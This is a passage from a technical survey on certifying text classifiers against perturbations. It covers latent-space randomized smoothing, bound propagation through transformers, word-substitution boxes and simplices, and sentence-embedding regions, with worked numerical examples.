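*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces CALM, a model that works on shorter pieces of text. An autoencoder compresses four tokens into a vector of 128 entries, and the language model predicts one such vector at a time by combining its internal state with random noise whose entries each lie between −0.5 and 0.5. For a fixed prompt, the possible noise values already form a latent box, and the map from that box to the next vector is continuous. A small decoder then takes four argmaxes in parallel, one for each token.

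Their first autoencoder encoded four tokens in a vector of only ten entries, but a tiny change to the vector could make it decode to completely unrelated words. They therefore trained the 128-entry version with noise. It decodes more than 99.9% of tokens correctly even after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3 to each entry. A verifier might be able to prove that every vector in a small ball decodes to the same four tokens, but that proof would cover only one piece of text.

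CALM still feeds discrete decoded tokens back into the language model, because performance dropped noticeably when Shao, Li and colleagues tried feeding back the predicted vectors instead. A 20-token text takes five rounds of four tokens instead of 20 rounds of one, so there are fewer layers to bound. But if three tokens are reachable at each position, each round has 81 possible continuations, and the whole text still has 3²⁰.

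*Projected Autoregression* (2026) describes a model that keeps the last few positions as vectors and refines them before committing to tokens. To commit, it projects a vector v onto the set of token embeddings, all of which have the same length R. If the projection picks the nearest embedding, it is an argmax in another form, because

‖v − emb_i‖² = ‖v‖² + R² − 2 v · emb_i.

Only the last term depends on the token, so the nearest embedding is the one with the largest v · emb_i. These products act as logits, so a verifier can apply the reachable-token rule to them. The refinement steps are continuous, but the jumps return each time the model selects a token.

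Continuous diffusion models for text can delay rounding until the end. They start with a random vector at every position, remove noise from all of them over many steps and then round each vector to a token. If the sampler doesn't round along the way, the whole path from the starting noise to the final vectors is continuous. But that path can be very deep, because diffusion can need dozens or even hundreds of network runs to produce a vector, which is why Shao, Li and colleagues chose a one-step method for CALM. With fifty runs of a 12-layer network, a verifier would have to bound 600 layers before the first argmax, and loose bounds at that point could leave many tokens reachable at every position.

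For these vector-predicting models too, no published proof appears to run from a latent region through the final tokens to a classifier's label.

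## Sampling latent codes for a statistical certificate

Randomized smoothing needs no bounds on the decoder, so the decoder can keep its argmax, random sampling and feedback loop. The method runs the decoder and classifier on many noisy copies of a latent code and takes the most common label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that it is also the most common label for noisy copies of any latent code within a certain distance. The guarantee covers the most common label, not the classifier's label for any single sentence, and it has a small, known chance of being wrong.

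### Why jumps do not matter

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the theorem for an "arbitrary base classifier", which here is the composed network f(g(z)). The smoothed classifier V is

V(z) = the most probable value of f(g(z + δ)),

where δ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every entry. Suppose f(g(z + δ)) equals c with probability at least p, and p is above one half. Then V(z′) = c for every code z′ with

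‖z′ − z‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) is about 1.96.

To see why this holds, let A be the set of codes whose decoded texts get label c. Noise centred on z lands in A with probability at least p. If the centre moves by a distance d that is small compared with σ, the old and new noise distributions largely overlap, so the probability of landing in A cannot fall far. Among sets with starting probability p, the worst case is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with the centre moving towards that boundary. The probability then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches one half when d = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

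A may therefore consist of thousands of disconnected regions, with an abrupt change of token at every boundary. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the general result, which holds for any measurable function with values between 0 and 1. The bound depends only on the function's average under the noise. The result also covers decoders that sample their tokens. In that case, the function is the probability that the sampled text gets label c, and each vote uses one text sampled with fresh randomness.

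### From votes to a radius

Nobody can compute p exactly for a realistic decoder, but sampling can bound it. Wong and Kolter did this for their generators of image variants. They used the procedure of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, but added the noise to the latent code instead of the image.

1. Draw 100 noisy codes, decode and classify each one, and take the most frequent label as the candidate c.
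2. Draw n new noisy codes, decode and classify them, and count the votes for c.
3. Compute a lower bound on p from this count, using a method whose bound is too high with probability at most α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return c and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new latent codes because the top label in the first batch may have led partly by luck, and reusing those votes would inflate the bound.

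The same steps work for text. Suppose one encodes "The film was a delight", draws 1,000 noisy codes around the result, and finds that the classifier labels all 1,000 decoded texts positive. If the true probability of a positive label were p, this would happen with probability p^1000, which is below 0.001 for any p less than 0.9931. The lower bound on p at a failure rate of α = 0.001 is therefore 0.9931. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is about 2.46, noise with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.23.

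| Votes for the top label | Lower bound on p | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 | 0.551 | 0.06 |
| 950 of 1,000 | 0.925 | 0.72 |
| 100 of 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 of 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 of 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Extra samples soon add little to the radius. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 unanimous votes increases it by only 0.37. A larger σ increases the radius proportionally, but it also moves the noisy codes further from the original, where their labels are more likely to differ.

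Wong and Kolter's results show this trade-off. They smoothed a classifier of small colour photographs over 12 kinds of corruption, including fog, blur and JPEG compression, with 10,000 votes per image. They chose three noise levels so that a unanimous vote would give a radius of 2.7, 3.9 or 10.2, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the distances at which real corruptions lie in the latent space. With σ = 1.22, they certified 66.1% of test images at radius 2.7 and 15.3% at 3.9. With σ = 3.19, the share certified at 3.9 rose to 39.4%, but accuracy on uncorrupted images fell from 94.0% to 86.7%.

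They certified no image at a radius of 10.2, which requires all 10,000 votes to agree even at the highest noise level. Smaller radii are still useful because most of the defocus blur and JPEG compression lies within 3.9.

### What the certificate covers

For the film review, the certificate means that V returns "positive" at every code within 1.23 of the review's code. The procedure returns a false certificate in at most one run in a thousand. But V(z) can differ from f(g(z)), the classifier's label for the one sentence that the decoder generates from z.

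The modified toy decoder shows the difference. It writes a text with "not", which the classifier labels negative, when z is between 0.3 and 0.5 or above 0.9. Noise can push z outside the range from 0 to 1, so this example applies the same rules there. At z = 0 with σ = 0.25, a noisy code gives a positive text with probability 0.908, so the certified radius is 0.33. The code z = 0.32 is within this radius, but the decoder turns it into "good not", which the classifier labels negative. The certificate is still correct, because about 69% of the noisy copies of 0.32 decode to the positive texts "good indeed" or "fine indeed".

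Anyone relying on the certificate must therefore use V in place of the original classifier. To classify a new sentence, the program encodes it, adds noise to the code many times, decodes each noisy code, classifies the results and takes the majority vote. If the new sentence's code lies within 1.23 of the film review's code, the true majority is positive. This holds even if the decoder doesn't reproduce the new sentence, because V takes the code as its input. The program only estimates the true majority from a sample, so it may sometimes have to abstain.

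The same votes also support a weaker claim, with the same confidence: at least 99.31% of the noisy codes around the review decode to texts that the original classifier labels positive. This is the property that requires most of a region to receive the label, with the normal noise as the distribution μ. If the centre moves by 0.5, the share is still at least Φ(2.46 − 1), or about 92.8%. Mirman and colleagues' bounds on such shares hold with certainty, but they require a line segment and continuous layers.

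The chance of at least one false certificate grows with the number of certificates. Certifying 1,000 reviews at α = 0.001 produces at most one false certificate on average. Lowering α to one in a million keeps the chance that any of them is false below 0.001, and reduces the radius for 1,000 unanimous votes only from 1.23 to 1.10.

### The cost of thousands of decodings

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) timed a similar pipeline in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*. A vision-language model takes an image and a prompt and generates an answer one token at a time. A second language model, the oracle, then labels the answer harmful or harmless. The researchers added the noise to the image and kept the prompt fixed. On four A100 graphics cards, 100 noisy images took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. The answers don't depend on each other, so the cards can generate many at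 once.

On average, 100 samples gave about 60% of the radius from 1,000 samples and about half the radius from 10,000. The radii for unanimous votes in the table above have nearly the same ratios. Certifying 1,000 reviews at 38 seconds each would take more than ten hours, and the smoothed classifier needs further decodings every time someone uses it. However, the number of samples doesn't depend on how many different texts the region produces, whereas branching over prefixes needs at least one case per text.

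High-dimensional codes cause a more serious problem. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of k entries has a typical length of σ√k, while the radius certified from 1,000 votes is at most 2.46σ. The text autoencoder SONAR uses codes with 1,024 entries, so with σ = 0.5 the noise has a typical length of 16 and the certified radius is at most 1.23. Nearly all the votes then come from texts decoded from points about 13 times as far from the review's code as the edge of the certified ball. The decoder has to produce sensible text at that distance, and the classifier has to give nearly all of it the same label.

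Wong and Kolter suspect that distant noise is one reason they certified nothing at 10.2. They put the noise's length at about 23, close to the edge of the learned set of variants (radius 28). But their architecture table lists a decoder input of 500 entries, and noise of that dimension with σ = 3.19 would have a length of about 71, far outside the set.

Making σ very small avoids this problem but can make the certificate almost meaningless. If all 1,000 noisy codes decode to "The film was a delight", the vote is unanimous because the classifier has labeled the same sentence 1,000 times. Judging such a certificate therefore requires knowing how many different texts the codes decoded to.

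### Smoothing applied to text

No published work appears to certify a text classifier by adding noise to an autoencoder's latent code and decoding the result. In *Label Forensics*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) carry out most of these steps, but to find out what an undocumented classifier's labels mean. They encode a sentence with the language model T5, add Gaussian noise to the embedding, decode it into a new sentence and query the classifier. They then run a binary search for the largest noise level at which at least 70% of the new sentences keep the original label.

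The noise level they call a sampling radius is a standard deviation, not a distance within which any label is guaranteed. The 70% is the observed share, with no confidence bound. A certificate would need a fixed noise level, a fresh batch of samples and a lower bound on the share. If that bound were 0.7, the majority label would hold within a distance of 0.52 times the noise level.

Their results do suggest that large majorities are achievable. They drew 100 embeddings for each label from the regions they had built around selected sentences, and decoded them. On average over five classifiers, 92.24% of the decoded sentences got the intended label, ranging from 86.6% for a five-level sentiment classifier to 96.0% for a spam detector. These samples came from regions around many different sentences, so the percentages don't give a radius for any one sentence.

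A ball in latent space is useful only if we know which real sentences fall inside it. In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) solve this for word substitutions with a system called CISS. It encodes a text as a vector s, adds normal noise and passes the result to a classifier built on BERT. The component called a decoder only converts the noisy vector into input for BERT and produces no text.

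CISS uses interval bounds to limit how far substitutions can move the vector. If entry i stays between l_i and u_i for every allowed combination of substitutions, the vector moves by at most

R = √( Σ_i max(u_i − s_i, s_i − l_i)² ).

If the radius computed from the votes is at least R, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every text that the substitutions can produce. CISS certified 90.58% of test reviews from Yelp and 76.45% from the film site IMDB, using 30,000 votes per review at α = 0.001. SAFER, an earlier method that smooths by substituting words at random, certified 80.63% and 69.20% with the same table of substitutes. Each vote in CISS takes fairly little compute because it does not generate a sentence.

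The noise level hardly affected these results. In a quicker test on Yelp, the certified share stayed between 90.1% and 90.5% as σ went from 0.5 to 4, because training adapts the encoder to the noise. A radius of 1.23 in one latent space therefore can't be compared with a radius of 1.23 in another.

The same link could in principle work for a text autoencoder. If interval bounds showed that the code of every synonym version of the film review lies within 1.0 of the original's code, the certified radius of 1.23 would cover them all. But CISS depends on a shallow encoder. When Zhao and colleagues tried to propagate intervals through BERT, which is deep like SONAR's encoder, the bounds were too loose to use.

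Seferis and colleagues come closest to smoothing a complete text generator, since their votes pass through a language model that generates text token by token. They say that finding a suitable noise distribution for text prompts is still an open problem. Using a latent code avoids this because Gaussian noise is well defined on vectors, although the certified region may not match any natural set of sentences.

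They also ask what happens when the oracle misjudges an answer. If it flips each label with the same probability ε, and q is the lower bound computed from its votes, the corrected bound is

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

With q = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, this gives 0.833. The correction raises the bound because random flips move a majority's share closer to one half. Seferis and colleagues conclude that q itself is a safe bound whenever q is above one half and the oracle's error rate is below one half.

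This conclusion depends on errors being equally likely in both directions. Suppose 45% of the answers are harmless, and the oracle labels all of those correctly but mistakes 30% of the harmful ones for harmless. It is wrong on only 16.5% of the answers, but it labels 61.5% of them harmless although 55% are harmful. The certificate for the oracle's own label would still be valid. When the aim is to certify the classifier f, we need no correction because f's own label is what we are certifying.

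### Adding noise to words

Noise can also be applied to words. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces or masks words at random, then repairs the text with a diffusion model before classifying it. The repair step can be any program because the theorem treats it as part of the function being smoothed. The certificate covers a limited amount of change to the original text rather than to a latent code.

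Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, aim to certify a number of changed words. Their method, CluCERT, keeps s randomly chosen words of an n-word text, replaces the rest with synonyms, and repeats this 1,000 times. It then groups the variants by meaning, keeps the largest group and lets a language model classify those texts. If an attacker changes d words, the chance that at least one of them is among the s kept words is

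Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With ten words, three of them kept, Δ is 0.3 for one changed word. In the worst case, a change among the kept words always flips the vote, so a label with 85% of the votes could fall to 55% and still win. For two changed words Δ is 0.53, and even a unanimous vote would not be enough.

CluCERT reports average radii of 1.58 words on short film reviews, 3.51 on news articles and 1.16 on mathematics problems, with ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier and α = 0.05. These are estimates rather than strict guarantees. The formula multiplies Δ by a factor γ, the probability that a change among the kept words flips the label. A proof needs the worst possible γ, but CluCERT approximates it using the original text's votes and an independence assumption. The proof also requires that the original and altered texts yield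 the same variant whenever the changed words are not kept. But CluCERT replaces the missing words with synonyms, which can differ once an attacker has changed a word.

### Shaping the noise to the data

When noise is equal in every direction, most of its length lies along changes that never occur in real data. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) instead fit the noise to the data around each input. They find the input's 500 nearest neighbours, compute the main directions in which those neighbours differ, and add more noise along directions with more variation. Rescaling each direction by its local standard deviation turns this into ordinary smoothing, so the theorem still applies. In the original space, the certified region is an ellipsoid rather than a ball.

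In the experiments, each classifier had 100 votes per input. Even a unanimous vote at α = 0.001 gives a radius of 1.5σ in the rescaled space. At σ = 0.5, the ellipsoid therefore extends at most three quarters of a local standard deviation in each direction, and it has no width in directions where the neighbours don't vary.

The table shows the share of CelebA photographs for which a smile detector's label was both correct and certified.

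| σ | Equal noise | Shaped noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93% | 92% |
| 0.10 | 72% | 92% |
| 0.50 | 45% | 92% |
| 1.00 | 45% | 86% |

The two methods certify regions of different shapes, and the same σ produces perturbations of different sizes because the shaped noise is also multiplied by the local variation. The gap at σ = 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that shaped noise gives twice the protection. At the highest noise level, the detector with equal noise classified every photograph as "no smile". Unlike Wong and Kolter's classifiers, it had not been retrained on noisy images. The test also used only 100 photographs. When Niazi and colleagues compared perturbations of matched size, the results suggested that restricting the noise to the neighbours' directions was an important part of the gain.

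The guarantee also requires reusing the original input's noise for any nearby input. A slightly different photograph has different neighbours, so running the method on it from scratch would create a different smoothed classifier, which the first certificate does not cover.

Shaped noise could help with the long, mostly irrelevant noise vectors in a text autoencoder's latent space. In one example from a space of image concepts, equal noise at σ = 1 moved the vector by 90.27 and shaped noise moved it by 5.15. But Niazi and colleagues did not test the method on text classifiers. Applying it to the film review would require several hundred sentences with codes close to the review's, and the ellipsoid would extend only in the directions in which those codes differ.

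## Certifying over regions around word embeddings

A text classifier takes word embeddings as input, so a verifier can leave out the decoder and certify the classifier over a continuous region of embeddings, which serves as a surrogate for real text. Ordinary bound propagation works here because the classifier processes a fixed number of vectors in one pass and feeds no tokens back. The shape of the region determines whether the certificate covers any sentence besides the original.

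### Balls around embeddings

The construction closest to image verification puts a ball of radius ε around the embedding of one or more words and keeps the other words fixed. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) study the maximal safe radius, the largest radius at which the label stays the same. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so they compute lower and upper bounds. Bound propagation gives the lower bound, a radius guaranteed to be safe. A tree search looks for replacement words that change the label, and the distance to any such word is an upper bound.

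Each radius is expressed as a fraction of the embedding space's diameter. A radius above 1 means the ball around a word contains the whole vocabulary, so no replacement for that word can change the label. This has been proved for some words in IMDB film reviews, using embeddings with only ten dimensions.

Most certified radii were far smaller. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of short passages from film reviews, the average certified radius fell from 0.278 with five-entry embeddings to 0.002 with 100-entry ones. With 50-entry GloVe embeddings, a common kind of pretrained word vector, it was 0.007, while the nearest word that changed the label was 0.646 away on average. The 0.646 figure is somewhat too high, because La Malfa and colleagues counted the full diameter whenever their search found no such word. Still, a ball of radius 0.007 probably contains no word except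 the original, in which case the proof covers only the original sentence.

Loose bounds explain part of this gap, and vectors that represent no word may explain more of it. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) point out in *The King is Naked* that a small patch of misclassified vectors can stop the ball from growing even if the patch contains no words. In the toy vocabulary, the classifier |e − 0.7| − 0.1 accepts both "good" (1.0) and "fine" (0.4) but rejects 0.8, so the safe radius around "good" is only 0.2, too small to reach "fine".

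This mismatch between a region of embeddings and the sentences it should represent is called the embedding gap. Another mismatch can arise because many embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, so "bad" may be close to "good". A ball wide enough to include useful synonyms may also include an antonym, which should change the label.

### Boxes around listed substitutes

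A verifier can guarantee that the region contains other sentences by building it from a list of allowed substitutes for each word. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, take up to eight neighbours of each word in a counter-fitted embedding space, which is adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. They drop a substitute if it makes the text much less likely under a language model.

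If S_i is the list for word i, including the word itself, and φ(w)_j is entry j of the embedding of w, the box for that position has the bounds

l_ij = min over w in S_i of φ(w)_j and u_ij = max over w in S_i of φ(w)_j.

This is the same kind of box that earlier enclosed a decoder's reachable tokens, except that here the list of words is given in advance. Any allowed text has a word from S_i at each position i, and that word's embedding lies in the box for that position. The boxes therefore contain every combination of substitutes, including those that change every word at once. A proof over the boxes covers all these texts and applies to the original classifier with no chance of error.

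The median IMDB review had 10³¹ allowed word combinations, far too many to test. Like the decoder's boxes, the regions around word embeddings contain vectors that don't correspond to any word, so the proof can fail even when the classifier labels every allowed text correctly.

Jia and colleagues therefore trained the classifiers to be easy to certify. The training loss included an upper bound, computed with intervals, on the error over all substitutions. They also passed each word vector through a learned layer before drawing the box, so that training could rearrange the vectors to make the box fit them closely. Without this layer, a convolutional classifier reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on development data.

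With both measures, the network was provably correct on every allowed version of 74.2% of 1,000 test reviews. It stayed correct on 75.0% under a genetic search for harmful substitutions, so at most 0.8% of the reviews were robust but not certified. With ordinary training, the same network was certified on 0.1% and stayed correct under the search on 7.9%. Certification took five seconds for all 1,000 reviews, while the genetic search took more than three hours. The two measures lowered ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%.

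Jia and colleagues found that avoiding verification by giving each word and its neighbours the same embedding merges too many words, because neighbours of neighbours must also share the embedding. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### A simplex for a few substitutions

Boxes allow every word to change at once, which is wasteful if the property concerns only two or three changes. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, use a tighter region for this case. Let x₀ be the text's embeddings joined into one long vector, and let p₁, …, p_M be the vectors of all the texts that differ from it by one substitution. For at most δ substitutions, their region is the convex hull of x₀ and the M points

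v_m = x₀ + δ(p_m − x₀).

They call this region a simplex. Each single substitution has moved δ times as far from the original as it really goes.

To see why the region contains every allowed text, take one with k substitutions at different positions, where k is at most δ. Each difference p_m − x₀ is zero except at its own position, so the text's vector is x₀ plus the sum of its k differences. This can be rewritten as

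x₀ + Σ (p_m − x₀) = (1 − k/δ) x₀ + Σ (1/δ) v_m,

with both sums over the k substitutions used. The weights on the right are never negative and add up to 1, so the text's vector is an average of the region's corners and lies inside it.

The verifier runs each corner of the simplex through the first layer and records the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These bounds hold for the whole simplex if the layer is affine and its activation function never decreases. From the second layer on, the verifier propagates ordinary intervals.

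The gain depends on δ. Suppose a substitution in a 20-word text can lower a first-layer neuron by 0.5 at one position and by 0.1 at each of the other 19. With δ = 3, substitutions can lower the neuron by at most 0.7. The simplex allows a drop of 1.5, three times the largest change, and the boxes allow 2.4, the sum of all 20 changes. If all 20 words could change, the simplex would allow a drop of 10, while the boxes would still allow only 2.4.

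Huang and colleagues compared training with these bounds against adversarial training, which trains the network on harmful variants found by a search. They tested shallow convolutional networks on SST and on AG News, a set of news articles in four categories. The table gives the percentage of test texts classified correctly, first when the researchers searched for harmful variants and then when they checked every allowed variant.

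| Allowed changes | Adversarial training, search | Adversarial training, every variant | Bound-based training, search | Bound-based training, every variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 synonyms | 76.8 | 74.6 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| SST, 3 typing errors | 74.9 | 25.8 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| AG News, 2 typing errors | 85.5 | 81.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

The second row shows that a search can greatly overstate robustness. For the adversarially trained network, the search found no harmful variant of 74.9% of texts, but nearly two thirds of those texts had one. For the networks trained with the bounds, the simplex method verified nearly as many texts as exhaustive checking did. For ordinarily trained networks, its bounds were usually too loose to prove much, although counter-fitted embeddings helped.

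With three synonym substitutions, no SST sentence had more than 5,136 variants, so checking them all was practical and gave the exact answer. Bounds become worthwhile when there are more variants, as with three typing errors, where one sentence had 1,436,026.

### Why attention loosens the bounds

These classifiers were mostly shallow, and Zhao and colleagues report that interval bounds grow exponentially with the number of layers. Attention in transformers also introduces products. Each word produces a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of one word's query with another's key gives a score, and the softmax of the scores gives the weights for averaging the values.

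In an ordinary layer, one factor in each product is a fixed weight, so a linear bound passes through without loss. In attention, both factors can depend on the same altered word. If a query entry and a key entry both equal t, with t between −1 and 1, their product t² is never negative. An interval verifier treats the two entries as unrelated, so it gives a lower bound of −1.

In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built the first verifier for these networks. They bound each product qk between two planes. If q and k lie in [−1, 1], the lower plane is −q − k − 1. For softmax, they bound the exponentials, add them up, bound the reciprocal of the sum, and multiply it by each exponential, again using planes. Multiplying the attention weights by the values requires another set of planes, and every step adds some error.

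They tested transformers with one to three layers, trained from scratch, and simplified layer normalization to make the bounds tighter. The table shows average radii for Yelp reviews when one word's embedding varies within a ball. For comparison, they searched the whole vocabulary for the closest word that changes the label.

| Layers | Radius from intervals | Radius from linear bounds | Distance to nearest label-changing word |
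|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The linear bounds are much better than intervals, but by the third layer they certify only 7% of the distance to the nearest harmful word. Vectors that don't correspond to words may account for some of that gap. The averages come from only ten test sentences, but the fall with depth is too large to be explained by the small sample. Shi and colleagues left out BERT because it was too hard to bound tightly.

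### Progress up to 2026

In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues introduced the multi-norm zonotope for transformers, which Liu and colleagues describe as part of an effort to make certification faster and more precise. In 2026, Liu and colleagues improved the planes with a method called BuFFeT. They observe that every product has a second valid lower plane, which is q + k − 1 in the example. Each lower plane is tight on a different side of the surface. BuFFeT mixes the two and tunes the mixing weights by gradient descent, much as Ryou and colleagues did for LSTM gates.

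When q and k both equal t, the first plane falls to −3 at t = 1 and the second falls to −3 at t = −1. Their equal mixture is −1 everywhere, which is a large improvement but still below the true minimum of 0.

Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT on SST and Yelp classifiers with up to six layers, and on the four-layer TinyBERT, again letting one word's embedding vary in a ball. With one layer, it certified radii close to those of the earlier linear bounds. The radii were up to 3.6 times as large with six layers, and up to about 2.7 times as large with TinyBERT. Finding the largest certified radius for a six-layer SST classifier took 16 minutes on average, compared with 11 seconds for the earlier bounds. They acknowledge that such a ball may contain few meaningful words, and suggest combining their verifier with regions built from real text.

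For a single attention head, a list of words can be easier to handle than a continuous region. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, shows how to find the exact worst case over listed substitutes. With the query word fixed, a head's output along one direction is

Σ_j exp(s_j) h_j / Σ_j exp(s_j),

where s_j is word j's score and h_j is its value in that direction. The output exceeds a threshold λ exactly when

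Σ_j exp(s_j)(h_j − λ) > 0.

Each term depends on only one word, so the verifier can choose the worst substitute at each position separately. It then adjusts λ until the worst sum is zero and repeats this for each possible query word. For 20 positions with eight choices each, it needs about 1,200 scores to cover more than 10¹⁸ texts.

If the query and another word vary in boxes instead, Ataei proves that the problem is NP-hard even with two words. The hardness comes from the product of query and key, not from softmax. So enclosing the listed words in boxes makes this one-head problem harder to solve exactly. Verifiers use boxes because the exact method does not extend to a stack of layers. After the first layer, the vector at each position depends on all the words, so each position no longer has a short list of possibilities.

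Ataei also developed a more precise bound for continuous regions, which bounds attention scores and values together instead of bounding one operation at a time. On every head of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, it was tighter than CROWN, typically by a factor of four to twenty. These tests perturbed the vectors each head reads and did not certify the full model's output.

### Changes that word lists leave out

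A paraphrase generator could reorder a sentence, shorten it or change its grammar, but with word lists, each substitute must take the original word's position. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska note that a proof for "the movie was good" may cover "the film was nice" but does not cover "an enjoyable thriller". Tokenizers that split rarer words into pieces add a practical obstacle, because even a one-word substitution may change the number of vectors.

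Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions to future work, and so does *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025). *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) counts insertions, deletions and replacements, so the length of the text can vary. A small limit on edits still excludes most paraphrases, which differ from the original in many places.

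The lists may also contain words that change the meaning. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 substitutions an attack had made using WordNet, a dictionary that groups synonyms by sense. Only 20.2% matched the sense of the original word in its sentence. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" fits, but WordNet also offers "urge", which belongs to another sense of "recommend". These substitutions had fooled a classifier, so an unselected list could contain a higher share of good substitutes.

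Counter-fitted embeddings had a similar problem. Chiang and Lee found that a word's 30 nearest neighbours included on average about one WordNet synonym, usually for the wrong sense of the word. WordNet is a strict standard, and Jia and colleagues use shorter lists with an extra filter, so their lists are probably better than this figure suggests. But the certificate requires the classifier to give the same label for every substitute on the list, including any substitute that should change the label.

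Even good substitutes can change the meaning when combined. In "a superb and gripping film", replacing "superb" with "decent" leaves clear praise, and so does replacing "gripping" with "watchable", but making both changes gives "a decent and watchable film", which is lukewarm. A classifier that predicts star ratings should probably give this version fewer stars, but the certificate requires the original rating. A person can review the lists of substitutes but can't read 10³¹ versions of a review to find the combinations that deserve a different label.

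## Certifying over regions around sentence embeddings

A sentence encoder turns a text of any length into a single vector, so a reordered or shortened paraphrase is embedded in the same space as the original. A verifier can therefore certify a classifier over one region that contains the embeddings of many paraphrases, including those that word lists can't cover.

A language model may write those paraphrases, but it only supplies sample points around which to draw the region. The proof doesn't require bounds on the model's decoder, so it doesn't have to account for token choices or feedback. The difficulty is now that the region contains infinitely many vectors, most of which are not the embedding of any sentence.

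### From paraphrases to a proof

Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023) presented *ANTONIO*, a tool that prepares such regions for standard verifiers. They left the encoder out of the proof because networks like BERT were far too large to verify. In the January 2025 version of *NLP Verification*, Casadio and colleagues used the tool to study two kinds of message a chatbot should recognise: questions about whether it is a robot, and medical queries. The procedure has five steps.

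1. Generate variants of each sentence. Some contain typing errors, some have words deleted or reordered, and some are rephrasings by a language model such as Vicuna.
2. Encode the sentence and its variants with Sentence-BERT, which gives vectors of 384 entries, and keep the 30 directions in which the data vary most.
3. Rotate the space so that its axes line up with those main directions, then enclose each sentence and its variants in the smallest box.
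4. Train a small classifier on the boxes. A gradient search looks inside each box for the point that the classifier gets most wrong, and training corrects the classifier there.
5. Ask a verifier, such as Marabou, whether every point in each box gets the right label.

The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, small enough for exact verification. A verified box gives a guarantee for any real sentence the encoder maps into it, much as certified regions in AuditAI's shared latent space do for real photographs.

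### A box in two dimensions

Suppose each embedding has only two entries, x and y, and the classifier labels a sentence as a robot question when 2y − x is positive.

| Sentence | Embedding | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Are you a robot? | (1, 1) | original |
| Are you a robt? | (2, 2.4) | variant |
| Am I talking to a machine? | (3, 2.8) | variant |
| Are you a bot? | (2.5, 2.6) | unseen paraphrase |
| Is there a human on the line? | (3.4, 3.1) | unseen paraphrase |
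| Do you like robots? | (2.8, 1.2) | different class |

The smallest upright box around the first three sentences has x in [1, 3] and y in [1, 2.8]. Its worst corner is (3, 1), where the score is −1, so the proof fails. It should fail, because the box also contains "Do you like robots?", which the classifier correctly scores at −0.4.

We can now turn the axes by 45 degrees, using the coordinates u = x + y and v = y − x. The three sentences move to (2, 0), (4.4, 0.4) and (5.8, −0.2), and the smallest box around them covers less than a third of the previous area. "Do you like robots?" is at (4, −1.6), outside the box. The score becomes 0.5u + 1.5v, whose lowest value in the box is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the proof succeeds.

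The rotated box contains "Are you a bot?" but not "Is there a human on the line?". The classifier labels both correctly, but the certificate covers only the first.

### Small regions and useful regions

Casadio and colleagues measure the effects of the embedding gap, the mismatch between a region and the sentences it should represent, with three percentages:

- verifiability, the share of regions that the verifier proves;
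- generalisability, the share of a set of test sentences whose embeddings fall inside at least one region;
- embedding error, the share of regions that contain at least one sentence from the wrong class.

In the two-dimensional example, one could also draw a square around each of the first three embeddings, extending 0.1 in each direction. The classifier is provably correct on all three squares, but none of them contains an unseen paraphrase.

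| Region | Verifiability | Generalisability | Embedding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three small squares | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Upright box | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Rotated box | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The same trade-off appears in real data, where small regions are easy to certify but larger ones contain new sentences. The next table gives results for an ordinarily trained classifier checked with ERAN, a verifier that uses bound propagation. Each cell lists the figure for robot questions first, then medical queries.

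| Region | Verifiability | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes extending 0.005 in each direction | 88.67% / 97.86% | 1.95% / 0.09% |
| Cubes extending 0.05 in each direction | 0.00% / 5.00% | 38.47% / 28.49% |
| One box around the whole class, shrunk to exclude known wrong-class sentences | 0.00% / 0.00% | 50.91% / 37.13% |
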